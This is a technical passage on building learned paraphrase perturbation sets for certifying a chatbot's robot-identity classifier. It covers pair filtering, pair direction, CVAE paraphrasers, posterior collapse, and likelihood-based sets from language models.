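Removing false pairs before training helps with both near misses and unrelated sentences, but an automatic filter also removes variety. In ParaNMT-50M, keeping only pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 lowers the share of non-equivalent pairs from 16% to about 1%, but also discards about 42% of the equivalent ones. The remaining pairs are worded more alike, sharing on average 35% of their three-word sequences, compared with 17% and 7% in the next two lower score bands. Even at an error rate of 1%, 10,000 validation pairs would include about 100 false ones, which is enough to determine the maximum over the validation set.

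The result also depends on which model calculates the similarity. For sentences in both ParaFusion and ParaNMT-50M, one embedding model gives GPT-3.5's rewordings an average similarity of 67% and the translated ones 87%, while another gives both about 95%. GPT-3.5's rewordings vary much more in structure, so a filter based on the first model might discard them for that reason even when they preserve the meaning.

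Relabelling by people is slower, but the developer can ask raters whether the chatbot should confirm that it is a machine in reply to both messages. Raters should accept "Am I speaking with a person?" and reject "Are you a nice robot?" as rewordings of "Are you a robot?" Zhang and colleagues report about 24 seconds per judgement. At that speed, five judgements on each of 10,000 pairs would take about 333 hours. Checking only the 1,000 pairs with the largest norms would take about 33 hours. That would be enough to correct the radius in the example, but most of the near misses would remain in the data.

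Relabelling can reduce coverage too. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of five raters agreed. For the chatbot, the same rule might remove indirect questions such as "Do you ever sleep?", which one rater may read as a question about identity and another as small talk. A developer could set these questions aside and test the classifier on them without requiring a particular label.

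If there isn't enough money to relabel everything, the validation pairs should come first, because one mistake in them can change the radius for every input. One bad pair among millions of training examples has little effect.

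## Whether the pairs have a direction: corruption and paraphrase

The order of each training pair matters too, because the generator takes the first member as input and learns to produce the second. A photograph clearly comes before its foggy copy, but either "Are you a robot?" or "Am I talking to a machine?" could come first, so the developer must choose one order or use both. This choice affects what the latent code has to contain and which messages a certificate covers.

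### Three properties of "is a variant of"

The statement "x′ is a variant of x" defines a relation between inputs. It is reflexive if every input is a variant of itself. It is symmetric if x is a variant of x′ whenever x′ is a variant of x. It is transitive if a variant of a variant of x is always a variant of x. A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation, and it divides the inputs into separate classes whose members are all variants of one another.

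| Relation | Reflexive | Symmetric | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Only if zero damage counts | No | Only if damage has no limit |
| Ideal synonymy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-way entailment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pixel norm ball | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learned set | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Corruption has a direction because it destroys information. Adding fog to a foggy photograph, for example, doesn't give back the clear one. Ideal synonymy, where one text is true exactly when the other is, has no direction because it is an equivalence relation. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) gives a short proof. Questions aren't true or false, but for the chatbot we can count two questions as synonymous when the same reply is correct for both, which is also an equivalence relation.

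One sentence entails another if its truth makes the other true. Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, give the example that "All children get the same education" entails "Education exists", but not the reverse. They had ten crowdworkers judge each of 520 sentence pairs for paraphrase and, separately, for entailment in each direction. According to *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), among pairs that annotators accepted as paraphrases, entailment held in both directions for only 64%, in one direction for 28%, and in neither for 8%. Many ordinary paraphrase pairs therefore have a direction that nobody recorded. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) suggests the more precise term "quasi-paraphrases" for sentences that are close but not identical in meaning.

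A learned set need not have any of the three properties. It contains x itself only if some code in the ball reproduces x, and training a generator only to turn clean photographs into badly corrupted ones does not require this. The set may not be symmetric either, because the prior network computes a different centre and scale for each input. Suppose sentences are points on a line, and the generator moves x by σ(x)·u, with u between −2 and 2. If σ(0) = 1 and σ(1.5) = 0.5, the set for 0 runs from −2 to 2 and contains 1.5, but the set for 1.5 runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and does not contain 0.

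### The pairing experiment

To test the effect of direction, Wong and Kolter trained three generators on the CIFAR10 corruptions. The first always received the original photograph and produced a corrupted copy. The second learned from random pairs drawn from the original and its corrupted copies, and the third from pairs of corrupted copies only. The errors in the table are mean squared errors on test images.

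| Training pairs | Radius | KL divergence | Closest member found | Random member | Furthest member found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original to corrupted | 28 | 69.3 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Original and corrupted, mixed | 34 | 160.6 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.20 |
| Corrupted only | 28 | 182.9 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.17 |

Wong and Kolter recommend conditioning on the clean image whenever one exists, and the KL column supports this. The KL divergence is an upper bound on how much information about the variant the code adds to the input. This bound is about 100 bits when the input is the clean image and 264 bits when the input is another corrupted copy. If the input is foggy and the variant is blurred, the code has to describe the blur and also supply any detail that the fog hid. The generator also has more to learn from corrupted inputs, since each photograph gives 132 ordered pairs of different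 corrupted copies but only 12 pairs that start with the clean image.

They also overstate the result when they write that every metric is substantially lower for the first generator. Its radius and furthest error are the same as for corrupted-only pairs, and its closest error is only slightly lower. The maximum rule sets the radius from a single pair, so the equal radii don't reflect a large difference between typical codes. The median code has a norm of 3.9 in the first generator and 10.8 in the third, so the typical variant is much further from the centre without the clean image. They suggest that the mixed generator needs the largest radius because it must produce originals as well as corrupted copies.

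The lighting data have no clean image to put first, so Wong and Kolter used random pairs there. The KL divergence was 65.8, about the same as for the centred CIFAR10 generator, but the two aren't comparable because the penalty on KL divergence was 100 times heavier for the lighting data. The experiment shows that a generator can work without a privileged member, but not how much worse it works without one, since there was no centred version to compare.

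Paraphrases are more like the lighting data than like the corruptions. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I talking to a machine?" each contain the information needed to write the other, so reversing the pair should be much easier than removing fog. Reversing a pair of captions is probably harder, because the code has to supply any detail that the input caption leaves out.

### A certificate at one wording

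Suppose a developer certifies the classifier at x = "Are you a robot?" and S(x) contains x′ = "Are you flesh and blood?" The certificate guarantees the right label for x′, but not for everything in S(x′). In the example with points on a line, a certificate at 0 covers 1.5, but not 2.3, which is a variant of 1.5. S(x′) may not even contain "Are you a robot?", especially if idioms rarely appeared as inputs in training. A developer who wants a guarantee around the message a user typed has to certify at that message.

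Certifying the classifier at every possible input would not solve this, because a useful classifier has to fail certification somewhere. If the classifier gives a single label to all of S(x) for every x, any two sentences connected by a chain of memberships must share a label. This is harmless with exact equivalence, because everything in the chain has the same meaning. With loose rewordings, a chain could run from "Are you a robot?" to "Do you work like a machine?" to "Do you work hard?", and a classifier that is robust everywhere would have to treat the last question as one about identity. Norm balls have the same problem, since small steps can turn any picture into any other. The aim is for the classifier to fail certification on inputs that users rarely send.

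Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, measured what is lost when words are merged along chains. Their defence against typing errors replaces each word with a code before classification. The most cautious version gives two words the same code if they can turn into the same misspelling. A typing error is one inserted, deleted or substituted letter, or a swap of two neighbouring letters, with the first and last letters fixed. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". This version therefore merges "at" with "about", although they share no misspelling.

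On average over six language tasks, these merged codes lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 86.2% to 72.7%, but the classifier was right on every allowed misspelling for 70.0% of examples. A second version did not follow every chain, so some words with a shared misspelling kept different codes. It was both more accurate on unaltered text, at 76.1%, and more robust to misspellings, at 71.3%.

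They also tested scrambled inner letters, where any reordering is allowed as long as the first and last letters stay in place. This is an equivalence relation, because two strings belong together exactly when they have the same first letter, last letter and letters in between. All scrambled versions of a word get the same code, so accuracy under the worst scrambling equals accuracy on ordinary text, at 81.4%. This is still lower than BERT's 86.2%, because a few different words, such as "form" and "from", are scrambled versions of each other.

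### Errors along a chain of rewordings

Some researchers treat paraphrase as an equivalence relation to get more training pairs. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, linked Quora's questions into a graph and added a paraphrase pair wherever a chain of duplicates connected two questions. These pairs and the non-paraphrase pairs they inferred enlarged the training set by 60.7%. In 90 cases, a chain connected two questions that Quora had labelled as different, and they changed those labels to "paraphrase".

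Some of the original labels look right. One changed pair is "When do people usually get married?" and "Why do people get married?", which need different answers. The 90 conflicts among some 400,000 pairs may undercount the errors, because a conflict shows up only if the data happen to include a label for the two ends of a chain. Chen and colleagues report that error on their enlarged test set fell from about 10% to under 6%. They built that test set by the same rule, so part of the gain may come from learning the rule, including its errors. On the original test set, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.0%.

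We can estimate how quickly a chain becomes unreliable. If each step keeps the meaning with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all 15 steps of a chain do so is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

A 95% rate is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues' raters rejected about one back-translated pair in twenty. At 99% per step, the figure is 86%. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) limits chains to a chosen number of intermediate texts, which is a sensible compromise. A developer who extends a corpus this way should have people check a sample of pairs at each chain length, because steps that each look acceptable can together change the label.

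### Fifteen rounds of paraphrasing

A language model can also generate such a chain by repeatedly rewording its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that the wording does not keep moving further from the original until it covers a large part of the possible rewordings. They had language models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences over 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input.

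The models settled into two-step cycles, with each text resembling the one two rounds earlier. The periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the prompt at random, alternating between four models and raising the sampling temperature did not break the cycle. Explicitly requiring varied vocabulary and sentence structure in the prompt lowered the score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. The average edit distance between texts two rounds apart was then still only 0.33, about half that of a direct paraphrase. After the first round, the models mostly exchanged synonyms.

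Always keeping the most probable candidate favours repetition. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found more variety with random sampling. Without sampling, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, GPT-4o-mini produced on average 24 to 31 distinct sentences in 50 rounds, depending on the type of text, and 104 to 163 in 500. In the last 50 of the 500 rounds, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one new sentence. But each chain kept returning to a core of about ten sentences, which made up an estimated 62% to 74% of its long-run output. These counts treat any difference in the string as a new sentence, so they overstate the variety. Longer starting sentences generally gave more variants, so a short one like "Are you a robot?" may give fewer.

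Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, looked at meaning instead of wording and also found that outputs converge towards stable points under repeated paraphrasing, but spread out under repeated negation.

The cycles also mean that the 46% estimate is too pessimistic for these chains. A model that alternates between two sentences stops making new mistakes, and Wang and colleagues found that similarity to the original fell in the first round and then mostly held steady. But an early mistake can persist. In one of their examples, the original text calls Australia "the best country in the world". By the third round, the text ends by calling it "one of the finest places", and none of the later rounds they print restores the stronger claim.

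Iteration is therefore an inefficient way to enlarge a perturbation set. It mostly adds rewordings that the model already tends to produce, which are unlikely to include the way a hurried user types. Wang and colleagues also measured how probable each text was as a paraphrase of its successor. The human original was improbable as a paraphrase of the model's first rewording, so repeated paraphrasing moves away from human phrasing more easily than it returns.

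Rewording the original many times is usually better than rewording each result in turn. If each of 15 direct rewordings is valid with probability 0.95, about 14.3 are valid on average. In a chain of 15 with the same probability of success at each step, where mistakes are permanent, the average is about 10.2. If a developer uses a chain, choosing a candidate at random in each round gives more variety than keeping the most probable one, with little loss of meaning in Wang and colleagues' tests.

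### Choosing a direction for text

For rewordings in which neither sentence has a special role, the developer can train in both directions by adding (x̃, x) for every pair (x, x̃). This is particularly useful for back-translated pairs, because it trains the generator to produce human-written sentences as well as machine-translated ones. Adding the reversed pairs makes symmetry more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since the prior network still assigns each sentence its own ball, so the developer should use the held-out pairs in both orders when choosing the radius. Pairs of the form (x, x) teach the generator to reproduce its input.

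Typing errors are more like corruptions, because the correct spelling is a natural centre. The developer can map each message to a canonical version c(x) and use S(c(x)) as its perturbation set. All messages with the same centre then share one set, so a certificate for one holds for all, provided the classifier also works from the centre. The mapping must also withstand attack. In Jones and colleagues' tests, a learned spelling corrector followed by BERT reached 35.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 73.4% for their better set of fixed codes.

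A canonical centre is much less useful for whole questions. Mapping every question about identity to "Are you a robot?" would make certification trivial, but a program that could do this reliably would already have solved the classification task. For the chatbot, it makes more sense to correct the spelling and then use a generator trained in both directions on the corrected messages.

A stricter rule keeps x′ only if x′ is in S(x) and x is in S(x′). This makes the relation symmetric, though still not transitive, and suits tasks where added or missing details matter. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) applies a similar rule by defining paraphrases as sentences that entail each other. Nighojkar and Licato paid people to write rewordings that passed an automatic entailment check but looked as different as possible from the source.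 Of 5,007 attempts, 64.6% passed. A generator trained for the same task passed on 59.6% of attempts with news sentences and 22.8% with tweets. The check can be wrong, but the figures suggest that requiring membership in both directions would discard many varied rewordings.

Literal entailment is also the wrong test for the chatbot, because it would probably reject "Am I speaking with a person?" as a rewording of "Are you a robot?" Mutual membership in a learned set avoids this problem, but a search over latent codes can miss a member. The rule is therefore more practical for filtering training pairs than for defining the set that a certificate covers.

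Some tasks, such as simplification, have a direction that the developer should keep. A simplified text may leave out details but should not add any. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) describes generators that take the desired direction of entailment as an extra input. For a classifier that must give the same label to a leaflet and its simplified versions, the pairs should run from the full text to the simple one, and people should check that the omitted details don't affect the label. Reversed pairs would teach the generator to invent details. For example, to turn "The clinic opens in the morning" into "The clinic opens at nine on weekdays", it would have to guess the hour and the days.

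## Training a text generator with a latent ball

After choosing the pairs and their order, a developer trains the generator. The closest text counterpart of Wong and Kolter's image generator is a CVAE that Gupta and colleagues had already built for paraphrasing. In principle the same method works for sentences, but a text decoder can learn to ignore the latent code, and words don't vary smoothly the way pixels do.

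### The CVAE paraphraser

Gupta and colleagues build their model from LSTMs, networks that process or generate a sentence one word at a time. In the encoder, one LSTM turns the source sentence x into a vector. A second processes the paraphrase x̃ together with that vector, and a small network converts its output into the mean and variance of the code z. A third LSTM processes x again to set the decoder's starting state. The decoder then generates the paraphrase, taking z as input at every word.

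The encoder and decoder both receive the source, as in the image version, so z only has to describe how the rewording differs from it. The prior is simpler than Wong and Kolter's because it is the same standard Gaussian for every sentence. This means μ(x) = 0 and σ(x) = 1, so the latent ball is the same region for every input. Gupta and colleagues sampled codes at random and did not set a radius. A developer could set one from the norms of held-out codes, as for images. A random draw from the 1,100-dimensional prior has a norm of about 33, so a ball needs roughly that radius to hold typical samples.

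The main measure of quality was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference. On image captions, the model averaged 39.2, against 37.0 for the best earlier system. On Quora's duplicate questions, it averaged 13.9 with 50,000 training pairs and 26.2 with 150,000, so a generator trained on few pairs is likely to be much weaker. Beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and returns the most probable result, raised the score with 150,000 pairs to 37.1.

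An output can get a high BLEU score even if it changes the meaning, because one wrong word lowers the score only slightly. Human raters gave the Quora outputs 3.57 out of 5 for relevance to the source, compared with 4.82 for the real duplicates. One output changed the city in a question about training institutes from Pune to Hyderabad, and another turned "What is my old Gmail account?" into a question about the account's password. An attacker allowed to pick any member of the set would look for outputs like these.

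The outputs also vary less than desired. Lin and Wan (2021), in *Pushing Paraphrase Away from Original Sentence*, decoded ten random codes per sentence with the same model and computed BLEU between every pair of outputs. On Quora questions, the average was 81.5, while the model's outputs scored only 36.1 against their sources, so changing z mostly produced the same rewording with small edits.

### When the decoder ignores the code

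In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the encoder's distribution of codes for every pair matches the prior, and the decoder stops using z. The whole ball then maps to one sentence. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues found that this happened in almost all training runs of a plain VAE on text (*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, 2015).

They attribute it to the strength of the decoder. An image decoder that predicts each pixel independently needs z to determine what the picture contains. A text decoder predicts each word from the words before it, and during training it receives the correct previous words, so it can predict well without z. Early in training the codes are mostly noise, and the decoder learns to ignore them. The encoder then receives almost no learning signal, and the easiest remaining way to reduce the loss is to bring the KL penalty to zero. A paraphraser's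 decoder also receives the source sentence, so it probably needs z even less.

Bowman and colleagues use two remedies. KL annealing raises the weight of the penalty gradually from zero to 1, so that the encoder can store information before the penalty takes full effect. Word dropout hides some of the previous words from the decoder. With both tuned, the KL divergence on a standard news corpus was 2 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits, so 2 nats can distinguish about e², or seven, equally likely alternatives. When they hid all the previous words, the divergence rose to 15 nats, but the test loss also rose, from 101 to 125 nats per sentence.

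Collapse remains a problem with newer models. Lin and Wan report that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, could drive the KL divergence to zero, so they kept LSTMs. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) still attributes collapse to the dominant decoder, and *λ-VAE* (2026) notes that collapse can be partial. According to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), recent text VAEs use pretrained transformers for both encoder and decoder and let z influence every layer of the decoder. This makes z harder to ignore, but a pretrained decoder also relies less on z to predict text.

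Posterior collapse can be abrupt. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold at which the KL divergence jumps. Collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the variance of the data along its most variable direction. A decoder that outputs word probabilities has no such variance, so the formula doesn't apply to it. But if text models have a similar threshold, a small change in the KL weight could cause collapse in a generator that had worked before.

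Reducing the weight too far causes the opposite failure. With a constant weight of 0.001, the model in *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) behaved almost like an ordinary autoencoder. Such models reconstruct sentences well but produce worse ones from codes that lie between those of real sentences, and an attacker may choose any code in the ball. Very light weights don't guarantee good paraphrases either. *Paraphrase Generation with Latent Bag of Words* (Fu, Feng and Cunningham, 2020) trained VAE baselines on Quora with weights of 0.001 and 0.0001, which scored 16.3 and 19.7 BLEU, against 25.0 for a similar model with no latent code. On captions, the baseline with the lighter weight scored slightly higher than that model.

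A developer has to test for collapse directly, because a collapsed generator makes certification look easy. If every code in the ball decodes to "Are you a bot?", a classifier that gets this one sentence right passes at any radius. The first check is the KL divergence on held-out pairs, where a value near zero shows collapse. Otherwise, the developer can decode many random codes from the ball, for example 1,000, for each of several questions and count the distinct sentences. The decoder should pick the most probable word at each step in this test, because a decoder that samples its words produces varied text even if it ignores z. The developer can also swap the codes of two pairs. If the loss on the observed paraphrases hardly changes, the decoder isn't using the codes.

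### Later uses of latent noise

Some later systems also perturb a latent code and decode it to text. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) bounds the perturbation by ε and so does define a set, but had to try several values of ε until the outputs looked like the original text.

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that outline the object in an image that a question refers to. It encodes the question with SONAR, a pretrained text autoencoder with a billion parameters, then samples codes near the question's code and decodes them into text. The attack penalises distance from the original code but does not limit it, so there is no fixed perturbation set. Adding a maximum radius would create one, but SONAR was trained on translation and reconstruction, which do not require the sentences within that radius to be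 rewordings of the question.

Fu and colleagues replace the Gaussian code with a bag of words. For each source word, their model predicts related words that a paraphrase might use, and the decoder generates a sentence conditioned on a sample of these words. People can read this code, which makes it easier to inspect, and limiting the allowed bags would define a perturbation set. That set would not be a ball, so a certificate based on Gaussian noise would not apply. The model scored 26.2 BLEU on Quora, about one point above the version without a latent code.

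Other methods add noise inside a language model without producing reworded sentences, so they can be used for training but don't define a set of sentences. *Latent Paraphrasing* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a learned perturbation set because it learns its noise from paraphrases, but it provides no way to check whether the noise covers a given user's message. Small networks added to the early layers multiply each word's features by random factors, and a learned mask protects key words such as names. Training adjusts the noise until the features at the end of the sentence have about the same mean and spread as they have across real paraphrases. A language model fine-tuned on new documents with this noise answers questions about those documents better than one fine-tuned on written paraphrases.

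Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, search for a worst case instead. For each query they look for the largest shift δ in the model's hidden features that satisfies

| J(δ) − J(0) | ≤ ε,

where J is the model's loss on the desired response. They then train the model to respond well despite the shift. The constraint does define a set of hidden features, but a shift qualifies only if the model already copes with it. That may be reasonable for training, but a certificate over such a set would be circular.

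They compared Llama-3-8b's responses with GPT-4's across ten paraphrases of each query, and its win rate on the worst paraphrase rose only from 1.4% to 2.0%. Training the model to answer consistently across written paraphrases gave 3.1%. Elsewhere the paper reports 5.0% for the same method and model, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) builds sampled latent states into the transformer's layers, each with its own prior. This noise comes from training on ordinary language modelling rather than on paraphrases, so it is not specifically tied to rewording.

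### What changes when the output is made of words

An image decoder returns pixel values, which change a little when z changes a little. A text decoder computes word probabilities, which also change smoothly, but greedy decoding then selects the most probable word at each step. The text therefore stays the same until a different word becomes the most probable at some step. This makes the generator g piecewise constant in z, so the ball is divided into cells, and all the codes in a cell give the same sentence.

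These cells can be large. The decoder in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) still got more than 99.9% of tokens (words or parts of words) right when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 was added to every coordinate of the code. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) reports high performance with noise up to 0.5. In 100 dimensions, noise of 0.3 per coordinate moves the code by about 3, so almost all of a ball of radius 3 around such a code might decode to the same text. Random noise can still miss a small cell that decodes to a different sentence, and an attacker might find that cell. A paraphraser may also have smaller cells, since both of these autoencoders were built or tested for resistance to noise.

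Squared error also makes no sense for text, because the numbers that represent tokens are arbitrary. Token 512 is no closer in meaning to 513 than to 40,000. Training therefore uses the negative log-likelihood of the observed paraphrase, −log p(x̃ | z, x), as its reconstruction loss. This loss depends smoothly on z, so a developer can still use gradient descent to search for a code that makes a given paraphrase likely.

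Gradient descent fails for the attack on the classifier. Inside a cell the sentence doesn't change, so the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to z is zero, and at the boundary it doesn't exist. One workaround, which Lin and Wan use to train their own model, is the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise to the log-probabilities, divides by a temperature τ, and passes on a weighted blend of words instead of a single choice. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5 for "robot", 0.3 for "machine" and 0.2 for "computer", then without the noise the blend at τ = 0.2 is about 92% "robot" and 7% "machine". Gradients pass through the blend, but it isn't text that a user could type, so the attacker has to decode the final code into an actual sentence and check that it still fools the classifier.

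Zinkovich and colleagues avoid gradients through the decoder. Their attack decodes each sampled code into a real sentence, measures the damage, and uses reinforcement learning to move the sampling distribution towards the most harmful codes. Every candidate needs a full run of the decoder and the attacked model, so adversarial training over a text perturbation set is likely to take much more compute than it did for images.

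Defining S(x) as the image of a ball requires a deterministic decoder. Many text generators sample words at random by default, which adds variation that the radius doesn't limit. Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.9 at each of 12 steps. From the same z, greedy decoding always returns the same sentence, but sampling returns that sentence only 28% of the time. Since a softmax gives every word some probability, sampling can produce any sentence up to the maximum length from any code.

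### A version of Theorem 1 for text

Wong and Kolter prove in their first theorem that a well-trained CVAE has a code in the ball whose output is close to the observed variant. Their proof assumes a Gaussian decoder, and they give no version for text. The adaptation below is ours.

Let the loss of a code z be −log p(x̃ | z, x). A sentence is discrete, so p is a true probability and can't exceed 1, which means the loss is never negative. Assume, as they do, that training has reached

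E_q[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] ≥ R,

where R is now at most 0. The average loss over the encoder's codes is then at most −R.

The original proof uses the average error to bound the lowest error near the encoder's mean. Wong and Kolter prove that step for any non-negative function, so it also holds for this loss, and the rest of the proof concerns only the two Gaussians over codes. With r again the radius that holds a share 1 − α of a standard Gaussian, some z in the ball of radius Br + √(Σᵢ Kᵢ) therefore satisfies

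−log p(x̃ | z, x) ≤ −R / (1 − α).

Greedy decoding is guaranteed to output x̃ if p(x̃ | z, x) is above one half. The probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so each token of x̃ must then also have a probability above one half, which makes it the most likely token at its position. In terms of the loss, −log p(x̃ | z, x), the condition is a value below log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

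The bound is usually far from that. Take a paraphrase of 12 tokens with an average loss of 1 nat each, so that −R = 12. With α = 0.5, the theorem guarantees a code with a loss of at most 24 nats, or a probability of at least about 4 in 100 billion. In 1,100 dimensions, half of a standard Gaussian lies within 33.2 of its centre and 99% within 34.8, so lowering α to 0.01 increases r by only 5%. It also cuts the bound to 12.1 nats, though no choice of α can bring it below the average loss of 12.

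To guarantee x̃ as an output, training would have to reduce the average loss to about 0.057 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 94% per token. As with images, fitting several variants of one input this closely requires informative codes, which increase the KL divergence and the guaranteed radius. Under collapse, the radius is the smallest possible, but the loss is no lower than it would be without a code.

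Greedy decoding can still produce x̃ when the loss is above 0.69. If each of the 12 tokens has probability 0.6, for example, the loss is 6.1 nats and greedy decoding produces the sentence. But even a fairly low loss doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose that at some code the decoder gives the observed paraphrase, "Is this a machine?", a probability of 0.30 and "Is this a doctor?" a probability of 0.35. The loss on the paraphrase is only 1.2 nats. Because the two questions differ only in the last word, greedy decoding produces the one about the doctor, which has a very different meaning.

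For text, the theorem still bounds likelihood, but it no longer shows that the set contains the paraphrase, even approximately. We could guarantee containment by defining S(x) to include every sentence whose probability reaches the guaranteed level at some code in the ball. However, that rule could admit up to 26 billion sentences for a single code at 24 nats, and about 180,000 at 12.1 nats. The theorem doesn't ensure that any sentences other than the paraphrase are rewordings of x.

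## Defining the set with a language model that has no latent code

Most people who need rewordings today prompt a language model with something like "Reword this question" instead of training a CVAE. Prompting takes minutes and usually gives more natural sentences. Such a model has no latent code, so the perturbation set can't be defined as a ball of some radius in latent space. But like the CVAE's decoder, the model assigns a probability p(x′ | x) to every possible output x′, which here also depends on the prompt. To get a perturbation set from this distribution, a developer has to decide which outputs count as members.

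### Four possible sets

The simplest rule is a likelihood threshold, which includes x′ in S(x) if p(x′ | x) ≥ τ. A length-normalised threshold instead requires the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p(x′ | x)^(1/N), to be at least t, where N is the number of tokens in x′. The set can also be the support of truncated sampling, which contains every sentence a sampler could return by choosing only from the most likely tokens at each step. Or the developer can draw n samples and use those as the set.

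| Set | Membership test | Size | Can a developer list it? | Meaning of the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood threshold τ | Score the sentence once | At most 1/τ | Yes, unless τ is tiny | How often the model must return exactly this string |
| Normalised threshold t | Score it and take the N-th root | Up to 1/tᴺ at length N | Only for short sentences | Average probability per token |
| Truncated support (top-k) | Check each token against the k likeliest | Up to kᴺ at length N | Rarely | Choices allowed at each step |
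| List of n samples | Compare strings | At most n | Yes, by construction | How many times the developer sampled |

None of these parameters measures a distance from x. The set may not contain the source sentence if the model rarely repeats a question unchanged, so the developer should add it by hand.

### Likelihood thresholds

The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so at most 1/τ sentences can have probability τ or more. With τ = 0.001, S(x) has at most 1,000 members, few enough for a person to read.

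Finding them is also manageable, because adding a token never raises the probability, and a search can drop a partial sentence once its probability falls below τ. At most 1,000 partial sentences of any given length can have a probability above 0.001, so for outputs of up to 15 tokens the search needs at most about 14,000 model runs.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that works this way. It always extends the most probable unfinished output, and they proved that no method of this kind can resolve everything above a given probability in fewer runs. They used it to bound how often a model's response to a prompt breaks a rule, such as a ban on toxic text. Checking one prompt took about two minutes for responses of up to 32 tokens.

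For the chatbot, the rule could be "the classifier labels this sentence as a question about identity". If every complete sentence above τ passes, the developer has proved that the rule holds for the whole threshold set, with no sampling error.

The sentences below τ can still matter a lot. In the toxicity tests, with a tolerance of 0.001, an average of 22% to 39% of the probability, depending on the model, remained unresolved because it lay in outputs too improbable to follow up. Those prompts asked for a continuation of a text, so the share for rewordings may be quite different.

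### Normalising for length

Longer sentences have lower probabilities because they have more tokens. If every token has probability 0.7, a 5-token question has probability 0.17 and a 15-token one 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 includes only the 5-token question. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.7 for both.

But normalising removes the limit of 1/τ on the size of the set. With t = 0.5, as many as 32,768 sentences of 15 tokens can qualify, and without a cap on length the set can be infinite. Suppose that after each "really" in "Are you really, really a robot?" the model gives another "really" a probability of 0.6. Each repetition moves the average towards 0.6, which is above t, so every sufficiently long version belongs to the set.

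Searching also becomes harder, because a partial sentence whose score is below the limit can rise above it again if likely tokens follow. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) handled this in machine translation by keeping a separate bound for each output length.

### What a truncated sampler can produce

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Without such truncation, every token has positive probability, so the support includes every possible text, and a guarantee over it would require the classifier to give every text the same label.

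If the language model allows three tokens at each of 15 positions, the set contains 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, strings. A small classifier that handles 1,000 strings a second could check them in four hours, but the developer would first need to run the language model about 7 million times to find which tokens it allows after each prefix. With 50 allowed tokens at each position (k = 50), the set contains about 3 × 10²⁵ strings.

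Because truncation works token by token, it can exclude common sentences and include very rare ones. With k = 3, it excludes a sentence whose first token ranks fourth, even if that token has probability 0.2 and the later tokens are nearly certain. It includes a sentence made of 15 third-ranked tokens with probability 0.05 each, although the sentence's total probability is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

Top-p has a similar problem. At p = 0.9, the allowed tokens hold at least 90% of the probability at each step, but over 15 steps the allowed sequences are guaranteed to hold only 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of the original probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) found that top-p removes too many tokens where the model is confident, and acknowledges that it is very hard to determine which kinds of sentences truncation excludes.

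*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) justifies truncation by proving that, if the model's errors are bounded, a high enough probability threshold on tokens removes every token that could not occur in the true distribution. But that distribution describes the text the model learned to imitate, so a token that makes a fluent question with a different meaning can still pass the threshold.

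### A finite list of samples

A list is the easiest set to certify over, because the developer can run the classifier on each member. Researchers also often use lists. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, treat the paraphraser as a distribution and draw a fixed number of rewordings of each question. They compare averaging a model's uncertainty over the list with taking the worst case, and warn that the worst case is sensitive to low-quality paraphrases.

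Their theory for questions reworded only at test time assumes that every rewording of x has the same distribution of rewordings as x itself. If that held, it wouldn't matter which wording the developer started from. The assumption is strong, because repeated paraphrasing by language models drifts away from human phrasing.

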